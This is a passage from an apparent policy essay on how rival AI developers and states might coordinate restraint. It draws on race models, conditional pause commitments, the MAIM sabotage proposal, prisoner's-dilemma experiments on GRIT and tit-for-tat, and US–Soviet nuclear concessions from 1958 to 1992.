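Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety research. Racing together would increase each firm's profits by 20 percent a year, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Slowing to its pace would reduce each firm's annual profit growth by about 10 percentage points, so both do better by pacing themselves if racing carries a disaster risk above roughly 10 percent a year. They may still race, however. Racing is the stable outcome when the risk is low, pacing is stable when it is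 high, and either can be stable in between, much as in the assurance game. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they may accept risks that the public would not.

In this model, restraint is easier when firms can see each other's capabilities. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Whether rivals should see each other's progress therefore depends largely on whether they can respond in ways other than cutting corners.

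### News of accidents and news of capabilities

Different kinds of news sent over a direct channel may have opposite effects. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity at 1, a leader that believes it is ahead by 1 and then learns that its rival has closed the gap to 0.2 lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.2. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so news that it has caught up could likewise end its restraint.

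News of an accident changes the rivals' estimate of the danger. If both firms in the earlier example had put the disaster risk at 5 percent a year, and a serious accident raised their estimate to 15 percent, both would now prefer pacing. They might still need to talk before slowing down, since neither would want to do so alone.

None of these models includes an accident report, so this is an inference from how they treat risk. Real reports can also disclose more than risk. A warning that an AI agent has broken into a foreign network reveals that the agent was able to do it, and a rival that learns of a halted training run may see a chance to overtake. It therefore matters what a warning leaves out as well as what it contains.

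### "We pause if you pause"

A conditional commitment protects the side that makes it from being the only one to hold back. If A and B each promise to pause as long as the other does, and each can see what the other is doing, they will either pause together or race together. In practice, though, one of them may cheat without the other noticing.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each side gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4. Suppose A secretly resumes training during a pause, and B has a probability *q* of detecting this in time. If B detects it, B starts racing too, and A gets 1. If B doesn't, A gets 4. Cheating therefore gives A an average of 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. If *q* is at least one third, this is no more than the 3 that A gets by honoring the pause.

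A larger prize requires much better detection. If winning alone is worth 10, cheating has an expected payoff of 10 − 9*q*, and the probability of detection, *q*, has to reach 7/9, or about 78 percent, to deter it. If winning alone is worth 40, the threshold is about 95 percent. The threshold also depends on how bad mutual racing is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave mutual racing a payoff of 2 when they set out the case for treating racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If winning alone is worth 4, this would raise the threshold from one third to one half, because a cheater would lose less by getting caught.

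If the winner's advantage is small enough, a pause may hold even if neither side can detect cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who each choose between a moratorium and a race. Racing lowers a player's safety level from 1 to 0.85. If this means a 15 percent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, even a player certain to win gets only 0.85 on average by racing. If the winner's advantage is 0.1, a player that loses safely gets 0.9, so neither player would gain by racing.

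The detection example leaves out late detection and false alarms. B may catch A too late to undo the damage. With the original payoffs, if A has by then built a lead that makes the remaining race worth 2 to it instead of 1, the chance of detection needed to deter A rises from one third to one half. If the remaining race is worth 3 to A, B has to be certain of catching A, and if the race is worth more, no chance of detection is enough. B may also wrongly conclude that A has cheated. If the chance of this is 5 percent each quarter, an honest pause has about a one-in-three chance of collapsing within two years, unless A can use a direct channel to clear up the misunderstanding.

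More players make a pause harder still. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ at 2, enmity at 1 and full knowledge, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42 to 67 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that a more fragmented industry devotes more of a fixed pool of resources to speed. Yet many race models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges this as a limitation, since companies and smaller states may also take part.

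Developers who never pledged to pause can undermine a pause between those who did. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Suppose, with the original payoffs, that an outsider has a 20 percent chance of overtaking two pausing rivals and leaving them with nothing. The pause is then worth 2.4 to each rival instead of 3, and *q* has to reach 53 percent instead of 33.

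Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would bring in other countries with benefits and, if necessary, sanctions. They propose detecting cheating by locating AI chips, monitoring their use and encouraging whistleblowers. *The IAEA Solution* models a trade in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

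### Voluntary pledges with penalties

In the example, the only consequence for a cheater that gets caught is that its rival stops holding back. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty, using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. In its main example, 100 developers meet in pairs and race for an average of 100 rounds. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but may lose everything in a disaster. Two developers can pledge to be safe before they race. If one then breaks the pledge, the other can slow it down, but loses some of its own speed by doing so. Developers who don't pledge face no penalty.

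At these speeds, the developers face a dilemma when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent: they would do better if everyone were safe, but copying successful rivals leads them to be unsafe. In the lower part of this range, the most common strategy was to pledge, keep the pledge with others who pledged, punish those who broke it, and race unsafely against anyone who refused to pledge. Refusing therefore brought no advantage, even though nobody punished it.

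The results depended on how much speed a developer gave up to punish a cheat. Pledges worked well when it gave up 0.3 units to take 1 from the cheat, but some cheats survived when it had to give up as much as it took away. Penalties from an outside institution had much the same effect as penalties from rivals.

Han and colleagues also found that punishing all unsafe development, whether or not the developer had pledged, could suppress risk-taking that benefited the group. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's own gains and harms no bystanders, so a 30 percent chance of one can count as worthwhile innovation. That assumption poorly describes the catastrophes that motivate proposals for an AI pause. The model also lets developers see whether a partner broke its pledge, so it does not address the problem of detecting violations. Its case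 for pledges is strongest where violations are easy to see and can be punished at little loss to the punisher.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that great powers would honor a voluntary pause, because their militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it. They rely instead on a threat they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to dominate others by building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals could begin by spying on the developer and covertly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and finally to missile strikes or wider hostilities.

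Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the default situation because a data center above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and burying one would add years to its construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A state that knows this should see little point in starting a race that its rivals won't let it finish.

If winning alone is worth 10 and sabotage reduces that to 0, the threat deters a racer when the probability of successful sabotage is at least 70 percent. That is only slightly below the 78 percent that a conditional pause requires, so the harsher penalty alone adds little deterrence. Timing makes a bigger difference, because a rival that discovers a secret project late may be unable to catch up by racing but might still be able to destroy the project.

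The threat of sabotage also requires a good deal of communication. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only a shared recognition of the situation. But they also want rivals to spell out the steps of escalation, make their readiness to attack common knowledge, and agree not to fortify data centers. Rivals would have to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps with the help of inspections. Covert sabotage is a poor way to send a warning. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which gives a saboteur cover, but a victim may therefore miss the warning or blame a rival for an ordinary bug.

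Critics worry that such a threat could start the conflict it is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are open to carefully designed deterrence, warn that MAIM depends on shared beliefs and risks escalation. They also list preventive war among the dangers of a race. Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a similar regime of mutual sabotage and expresses considerable uncertainty about its stability.

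False alarms could lead a state to attack a rival that has no secret project to build superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has such a project. Intelligence agencies would detect it 80 percent of the time, but would also raise an alarm 10 percent of the time when there was no project. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is only about 30 percent, so a state that attacked on every alarm would usually be attacking a rival without one. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent, an alarm would be right about 81 percent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand such inspections. But inspections would also show a state what to attack, so its rival may refuse them even if it has no secret project.

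## Laboratory experiments on announced concessions and reciprocity

Formal models assume that rivals understand the game and respond to a concession in whatever way serves them best. Psychologists and economists have tested how people respond by having them play repeated prisoner's dilemma games, often against a programmed opponent presented as another person. An experimenter can change one thing about that opponent, such as whether it announces its moves, and compare the results.

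### GRIT against tit-for-tat

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold led a series of experiments on GRIT, Osgood's strategy of small, announced concessions. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 individuals and 32 groups play 30 rounds. Each faced one of four opponents:

- a GRIT opponent, which stated its general intentions, announced specific choices and sometimes retaliated when the player exploited it;
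- a competitive opponent, which used announcements to deceive;
- a tit-for-tat opponent, which copied the player's previous choice and sent no messages;
- a control opponent, which cooperated half the time.

Both groups and individuals cooperated most with the GRIT opponent. Announcements alone can't explain this, because the deceitful opponent made them too. The comparison between GRIT and tit-for-tat is harder to interpret because those opponents differed in both what they said and how they played.

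In the last ten rounds, all four opponents cooperated every time and announced nothing, so only players' memories of earlier rounds could have sustained GRIT's advantage. That advantage disappeared toward the end of those rounds. Players seem to have responded more to the opponent's current behavior than to what it had done ten or twenty rounds before.

In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) compared GRIT with tit-for-tat and complete cooperation. They classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors, and each played ten rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time. The opponent then switched to one of the three strategies for ten more rounds. Only GRIT drew a cooperative response, even from competitors, who had less faith in people's truthfulness than cooperators did. Complete cooperation was more generous to players than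 GRIT but less effective, plausibly because they took unlimited generosity for foolishness and exploited it.

Real rivals usually start with a history of hostility. Lindskold, Betz and Walters (1986), in *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates*, recreated this in two studies with 200 people. In the first, some opponents refused to cooperate at all, and others used threats to extract cooperation that they then exploited. In the second, the opponent sent threats, insults or challenges. When the opponents switched to carefully explained conciliation, players cooperated more, whatever form the hostility had taken. But when the opponent in the second study lapsed into competition without explanation, players became highly competitive again.

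Of these experiments, Betz (1991), *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, most closely resembled an arms race and found the clearest danger in GRIT. Eighty people played a game described as an arms race, with six choices instead of the usual two. Their opponent played GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without messages, so Betz could separate the effects of the messages from those of the strategy. Players cooperated more with GRIT than with tit-for-tat, and most when GRIT came with messages. But they also took advantage of the GRIT opponent more often. Messages reduced the deception, though Betz still thought GRIT might need changes to prevent exploitation.

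These experiments were small, and Lindskold or Betz, who collaborated, worked on all of them. They also didn't test the hardest part of GRIT, deciding to go first, because a program made every opening concession and lost nothing when a player exploited it. In the Yoder and Haynes experiment described earlier, students faced one another, and pairs of security seekers with little trust usually failed to reach mutual restraint.

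### "I will" and "If you will, I will"

Conditional commitments are safer to make than unconditional ones, but they may be less persuasive. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, had 48 people play 30 rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. After the tenth round, some players received a handwritten note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others received one that said "I will cooperate" and added that both players had to cooperate to get the most points. The rest received no note.

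Either note led to more cooperation than no note. The unconditional note had the larger effect, particularly in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and was easiest to exploit. Lindskold and Finch attributed the difference to the intentions players inferred from each note. "If you cooperate, I will" leaves open who should move first, and a suspicious player can read it as a threat.

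This is weak evidence against conditional pledges between AI developers. The unconditional note also gave a reason, that cooperation would earn both players more, which may explain some of its effect. If the three conditions were the same size, each had only 16 people, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large difference. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. The unconditional note worked best in the final ten rounds, whereas in the 1978 experiment GRIT's advantage had faded by the end of the same stage.

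A developer could also combine unconditional and conditional promises. It might take a small step unconditionally, such as publishing the results of a safety test, explain why, and offer to take a larger step if rivals match it. Rivals could judge the offer by the small step, and the condition would limit the developer's losses if they did nothing.

### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

Tit-for-tat owes its reputation to tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran, in which experts submitted computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry and scored highest. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, summarize Axelrod's explanation, which is that tit-for-tat never starts a conflict, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other side cooperates, and is easy to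 understand.

Tit-for-tat's poor showing against GRIT is consistent with its tournament results. It opened with cooperation in the tournaments, but in the 1983 experiment it took over after ten rounds in which the opponent had competed half the time. A strategy that only copies the other player's last move cannot lead two competing players back to cooperation. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed laboratory research and studies of relations between nations, and found that both supported combining general reciprocity with unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition.

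Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two AI companies both follow it, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier: 3 each for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 0 for restraining alone and 1 each if both race. One month A races by accident. The next month B retaliates, while A copies B's earlier restraint. Then A retaliates while B restrains itself, and they keep alternating. Each gets 4 and 0 in alternate months, an average of 2 instead of 3, until another mistake either restores cooperation or sets both racing. If random errors keep reversing their choices, however rarely, both companies will show restraint at the same time in only a quarter of months in the long run.

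Something similar happens between governments. Van Lange and colleagues cite the South Korean airliner that strayed over the Soviet Union. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and Cold War tensions escalated briefly but sharply.

One remedy is generosity, or letting some offenses pass. Axelrod suggested a version of tit-for-tat that cooperates 10 percent of the time when it would otherwise retaliate. If both companies did this, a single mistake would lead to nine retaliations on average. If they let a third of offenses pass, the average would fall to two. This invites some exploitation, but with these payoffs a rival that always raced against a company this forgiving would average 2, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

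Another repair is contrition. If A knows that it broke its restraint by accident, it can accept B's retaliation without answering it, and both can return to cooperation after a single exchange. Contrition works without forgiveness from B, but only if A knows about the mistake. If B retaliates for something that never happened, A will see an unprovoked attack and has no reason to let it pass.

Van Lange and colleagues tested generosity on people. Their participants, who averaged 21 years old, played 53 rounds, giving a partner between 0 and 10 coins in each. A coin was worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. The partner was a program that gave 6 coins in the first round and then returned either what it had last received or one coin more. In eight of the rounds, the computer took two coins from what one side had meant to give. The instructions had warned participants that the computer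 would sometimes change choices, but only the giver learned when it had. Some participants played without these errors. The table shows the average number of coins the 184 participants in the analysis meant to give.

| Whose gifts the computer reduced | Partner returned the same number | Partner added one coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 7.63 | 6.77 |
| Both players' | 5.15 | 6.81 |
| Only the participant's | 5.47 | 6.57 |
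| Only the partner's | 4.60 | 6.30 |

Errors cut giving by about a third when the partner reciprocated exactly, but made no significant difference when the partner added one coin. Exact reciprocity appeared to do better when there were no errors, but that advantage was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that generosity did harm even in that case.

Participants also rated the exact partner less kind and more selfish when there were errors, even when the computer reduced only the participants' own gifts. Those participants could have worked out that the partner was responding to an error, but without a direct channel they could not tell the partner about it.

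The partner was again a program, however, and people choosing for themselves may be less generous. Cason and Mui (2018) let individuals and groups choose from a long list of strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes reversed a move. Groups chose tit-for-tat and forgiving strategies more often than individuals did, but the strategy both chose most often was never to cooperate.

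### How much talking helps

Experimenters have also let players talk freely. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analyzed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that communication significantly increased cooperation. Players usually didn't behave as they would if they were purely self-interested. For instance, talk shouldn't affect a selfish player in a strict prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

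Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average player who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84 percent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which lowers the 84 percent figure to about 68 percent. Whether players talked before or during a repeated game made no statistically detectable difference.

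A text message between two governments is more like the written notes than the conversations. But the figures 1.21 and 0.46 come from separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, examined three possible reasons why conversation raises cooperation so much: it might make players feel closer, let them make promises that they then dislike breaking, or help them judge how cooperative the other person is. Face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points in their experiment. They attributed about 74 percent of the increase, or some 41 points, to players judging the other person and acting accordingly. The later, published version of the paper also describes the commitment created by promises as important.

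In signaling terms, players were identifying the security seekers. In the preregistered experiments reported in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, cooperation stayed high when people who cared about others' payoffs played only with each other, which confirms that the type of partner matters. A negotiator may learn something similar about a counterpart by meeting in person. However, diplomats have far more practice than students at hiding their intentions, and the counterpart may not be the one who decides.

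### From students to AI rivals

Many of these studies tested individuals, whereas AI developers and governments are organizations. Lindskold and Collins found GRIT as effective with groups as with individuals. But a few people playing together have no factions competing for control, and one part of the group cannot break a promise without the others knowing. Van Lange and colleagues also cite research showing that groups cooperate with each other much less than individuals do. In *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2012) found that trust predicted cooperation less well between groups than between individuals.

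In most of the experiments, each player faced one opponent, and cooperation is harder with more rivals. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, varied the number of players while holding constant the payoffs for cooperating alone, defecting alone, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. Cooperation fell as the number of players rose, which they attributed to players being less sure what the others would do. Communication might offset some of this decline, since Balliet found that it has a stronger effect in larger groups. That is a reason to include all the leading developers in one channel rather than connecting them in pairs.

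The type of dispute may also matter. *Reaching for ripeness* (Barkat, 2019) compared unilateral gestures, including apologies and sharing resources, in conflicts over identity and over resources. Identity conflicts produced less trust and more negative judgments of the other side, although similar gestures could help in both. A government that sees AI leadership as part of its national standing may therefore be harder to reassure than one that mainly wants chips or market share.

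Large stakes can undermine reciprocity. With the payoffs in the example, a company that breaks its restraint once gains 1 that month and loses 3 the next if its rival retaliates. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, the company gains 7 and still loses 3, so even certain retaliation no longer deters it. A decisive advantage could be worth even more, and the rival might never have a chance to retaliate. In the experiment with coins, by contrast, participants earned about $6 and a chance to win a book voucher, and they had 53 rounds in which to punish a breach or recover from one.

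The finding about mistakes holds up best despite these differences, because it follows from the logic of retaliation and the experiment with coins found the same pattern in people. AI rivals also have more trouble than the students did telling accidents from attacks. A student could always see how many coins had arrived, while a developer may not know whether an intrusion happened, who was behind it or whether anyone ordered it. Rivals who intend to answer every offense in kind therefore need a quick way to ask each other about it first. The case for generosity is weaker when a single offense could be decisive, because forgiving it might be fatal.

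The experiments also give fair support to announcing a concession and then visibly carrying it out, since GRIT did better than both silent reciprocity and deceitful announcements. That advantage depends on the other side being able to see whether the concession is carried out. Students learned their opponent's choice after every round, but a rival lab can't watch a training pause in the same way, so it may be unable to tell an honest announcement from a deceitful one. The size of these effects deserves less weight, and the superiority of unconditional promises deserves even less, because it rests here on one experiment with 48 people.

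## Reciprocal unilateral steps between nuclear powers

The United States and the Soviet Union offered each other concessions between 1958 and 1992, when both had a great deal to lose, unlike the programmed opponents in most of the laboratory experiments. One pause in nuclear testing was followed by the largest nuclear explosion in history. Later, the two sides took thousands of warheads out of service through an exchange of announcements, without a treaty.

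### The testing moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, as they opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. No treaty required this pause, which lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The test ban talks stalled over inspection. Seismic stations could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Western negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow had accepted such visits in principle in June 1957 but refused to say how many it would allow. The JFK Library says Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would act as spies and expose how much they had exaggerated their number of deliverable weapons. A state may therefore refuse inspection to hide weakness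 rather than cheating, and other states cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

In February 1960 the United States proposed starting with a ban on atmospheric tests, which are easier to detect, and the Soviet Union refused. A month later the Soviet Union called for a voluntary moratorium on all major tests, and the West refused to agree without better means of detection. In May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (Project Syndicate, 2011) recalls that weapons establishments had wanted to resume testing from the start. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to allow tests of small tactical weapons.

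On August 31, 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Kremlin announced that it would resume nuclear testing. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes the decision to the deadlock over inspection. Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany, according to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, and he rejected Kennedy's proposal to outlaw atmospheric tests. The United States set off a small underground explosion on September 15. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation," according to Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. In late October, Soviet engineers exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons.

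The pause had still lasted 34 months without inspectors, longer than a skeptic might have predicted. But both sides had kept the ability to test. Their laboratories continued designing weapons, and either government could secretly prepare a new series of tests during the moratorium, then end the pause when it suited them best. A pause in AI training would have the same weakness if developers could keep buying chips and planning their next training run.

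### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

Less than two years later, the same two leaders managed a much more successful exchange:

- On June 10, 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.
- Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The Soviet Union also agreed not to test in the atmosphere during negotiations on a treaty.
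- Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up the hotline.
- In late July negotiators completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.
- In the following months each side announced cuts in military spending and in production of fissile material for weapons, as well as modest troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, notes that the two sides did not negotiate these steps in detail.

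The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment." He thought small unilateral gestures reduced tension enough for serious negotiation to begin. The exchange slowed in the autumn, and Etzioni believed this was partly the American administration's choice, because officials feared that Western hopes were rising too high and that allies, especially West Germany, were uneasy. If he was right, relations improved while the gestures continued and stopped improving when they ended, as one would expect if the gestures caused the improvement.

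The gestures gave up little. The United States had carried out a large series of atmospheric tests in the Pacific the year before. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a study of how American officials interpreted Soviet signals, reports that Khrushchev had been shifting resources to missiles since 1960. He could therefore spare some bombers. According to the theory of costly signals, neither gesture should have convinced a suspicious rival of anything. They make more sense as a way for two leaders who already wanted an agreement to find out that the other did too.

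That fits the main rival explanation, that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had already changed both sides. The New York Review of Books (1970) described the treaty as the upswing after the terrifying low of Cuba, and The Nation's *JFK's Presidential Courage* traces Kennedy's change of course to his awareness of how little control he had during the crisis. On this account, the crisis led to both the speech and the Soviet response, and the treaty might have come without the speech.

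The timing counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Soviet propaganda about disarmament hardened between March and May 1963, well after the crisis, and became more restrained only from June. The crisis may have made both leaders willing to deal, while the speech gave them an occasion. The Soviet dispute with China may also have played a part. Wang (2020) describes how the treaty worsened this growing dispute. Because Khrushchev was already losing his main ally, he risked less by reaching an agreement with Washington.

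Private diplomacy also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the public gestures. Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's advisers, told WGBH that the president had instructed his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to come back with a treaty. Harriman's team expected to discuss a complete ban. The treaty they brought home allowed underground tests, which had caused the dispute over inspection. The two sides therefore no longer had to settle that dispute, but both could go on developing weapons.

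It is also not clear that Kennedy was deliberately following Osgood's GRIT strategy. Bidgood points out that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book, sent by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan. This shows that the book reached the White House, but not that Kennedy used it.

### Gorbachev's two offers

Mikhail Gorbachev began a unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing in August 1985, a few months after taking power. He invited the United States to join and extended the moratorium several times. The Reagan administration, which was modernizing its nuclear arsenal, kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

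The offer may well have been sincere. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, describes Gorbachev as morally revolted by nuclear weapons and little interested in the technical details of the arms race. But Washington could observe only that Soviet tests had stopped, not his motives, and the Soviet Union could resume testing at any time, as it had in 1961.

In December 1988, Gorbachev promised in his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988* to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 people within two years without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991, and to withdraw units trained to assault river crossings.

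The second offer was harder to reverse and easier to observe. A government can end a test moratorium in a day, but it takes years to rebuild a disbanded division. Foreign intelligence services could watch tanks leave Central Europe, but they could also detect most nuclear tests, so visibility alone doesn't explain why the first offer failed. The troop cuts also mattered more to the West because, as the National Security Archive explains, they addressed its greatest fear about a war in Europe, Soviet superiority in conventional forces. Arnold Horelick, a Soviet specialist at the research organization RAND, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed* that he cared less about the 500,000 soldiers than about the six divisions and their roughly 5,000 tanks.

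The cuts also carried a political risk for Gorbachev. The Los Angeles Times' *At the Turning Point on Conventional Arms* (1988) reports that the Soviet general staff had fiercely opposed them. According to Bowen, Gorbachev won the leadership's consent by outlining his plan without giving the numbers. Bowen argues that this kind of risk makes a signal credible. Officials look for evidence that a rival leader has endangered his own position, because a leader can usually pass ordinary burdens on to the population.

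American analysts had expected some reduction, but not one this large. Douglas MacEachin, who directed Soviet analysis at the CIA, told senators that people would have called his office crazy if it had predicted such a cut a week earlier. The office had struggled to get people to consider even cuts of 50,000 to 60,000.

The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* was skeptical of the Soviet cuts. It argued that a shrinking pool of recruits was already making it hard to keep 5.1 million people in the military, that the Soviet military would still be more than twice the size of the American one, and that the cuts might fall on construction workers rather than combat troops.

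The incoming president, George H. W. Bush, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, understood the message but did not yet believe that Soviet aims had changed. Scowcroft said in January 1989 that Gorbachev was probably conducting a peace offensive to divide the Western alliance. Both also worried that hardliners might overthrow him, so the same risk that made his offer believable raised doubts about whether it would last. In September the administration's formal policy was still to seek changes to the Soviet military that Moscow would find very hard to reverse. In October American intelligence reported that the withdrawals were proceeding as promised and would significantly weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. Bowen finds that Bush began to reassess Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev at Malta, a year after the speech.

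By then Gorbachev had a long record of concessions, including signing the 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles and beginning to withdraw from Afghanistan. The troop cuts changed expectations about what he would do, but changing beliefs about what he wanted took all of these steps and probably the upheaval in Eastern Europe as well. It would be unfair to attribute the whole difference between 1985 and 1988 to the design of the two offers.

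### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The quickest exchange came in 1991, as the Soviet state was falling apart. On September 27 Bush unexpectedly announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ballistic missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. However, it kept the option of returning them in a crisis.

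Gorbachev responded on October 5, eight days later. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he pledged to eliminate nuclear artillery munitions, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to move naval tactical weapons into central storage. He also pledged to separate the warheads from air defense missiles and destroy some of them. On January 29, 1992, Boris Yeltsin confirmed the pledges on behalf of Russia and expanded them somewhat.

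By comparison, the two countries began the START negotiations on long-range weapons in 1982 and did not sign a treaty until July 1991. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, Sokov and Potter (2018) point out that such cuts were faster partly because presidents could make them without legislative approval.

NTI, a nuclear security organization, estimates that the initiatives led the two sides to withdraw perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons. The weapons the United States destroyed included about 2,100 ground-launched ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) reports that the total American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years, mostly because of the initiatives and partly because of START.

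Nobody can give an equally precise figure for Russia. The pledges were politically rather than legally binding and included no means of verification, which made an answer possible within eight days. According to UNIDIR's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, the two sides never agreed on data and declared only what proportions of their weapons they would eliminate or store. American officials later said that Russia had not carried out all its pledges, while Moscow maintained that it essentially had. Without an agreed starting number or inspections, neither side could settle the dispute, which was still going on decades later.

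Both governments also had reasons to make the cuts whatever the other did. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so many American short-range weapons in Europe no longer had a plausible target. After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, Bush had reason to fear that the disintegrating Soviet state would lose control of small, portable warheads, and Moscow shared that fear. Announcing the cuts together gave each side political cover and made the other's response easier, but the initiatives are weak evidence that a concession can persuade a reluctant rival to give up something it wants.

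### Forgotten concessions

Accounts of reciprocal steps usually feature Kennedy and Gorbachev and give less attention to concessions that the other side did not return. Bowen studied nine Soviet attempts at reassurance between 1955 and 1988 and judged that American officials recognized five as genuine. This classification depends on Bowen's reading of Soviet motives, but the nine cases include several that the usual accounts leave out.

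Between 1955 and 1960 Khrushchev announced a series of troop cuts that would reduce Soviet forces from 5.7 million to 2.4 million. When the Soviet premier presented the 1956 cut to Eisenhower as proof of goodwill, Eisenhower replied that Moscow was only starting reductions that the United States had begun after the Second World War. American officials thought economic weakness had forced the cut. The 1960 cut was too large to explain away, and Khrushchev was visibly challenging his own generals. The administration accepted that he meant to reassure the West, but thought nuclear missiles made up for the lost troops. It did not match the cut, and the U-2 incident followed within months.

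Austria is an even more discouraging example, because it shows that meeting a condition a rival set in advance does not guarantee that the rival will reciprocate. In 1953 Eisenhower named a treaty on Austria as one act that would show Soviet sincerity, and said that the United States would meet Moscow halfway. Two years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty and agreed to withdraw its troops. Eisenhower's administration saw this as a maneuver to weaken the American position in Europe.

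These cases help correct for the tendency to remember successes, but they can't show what would have happened otherwise. Leaders make concessions when they expect a good reception, so relations are often already improving when they do. They also exchange letters and send envoys. A public gesture followed by a public response may be the visible part of a private arrangement, or both governments may be reacting to the same scare.

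### Reciprocity in four decades of data

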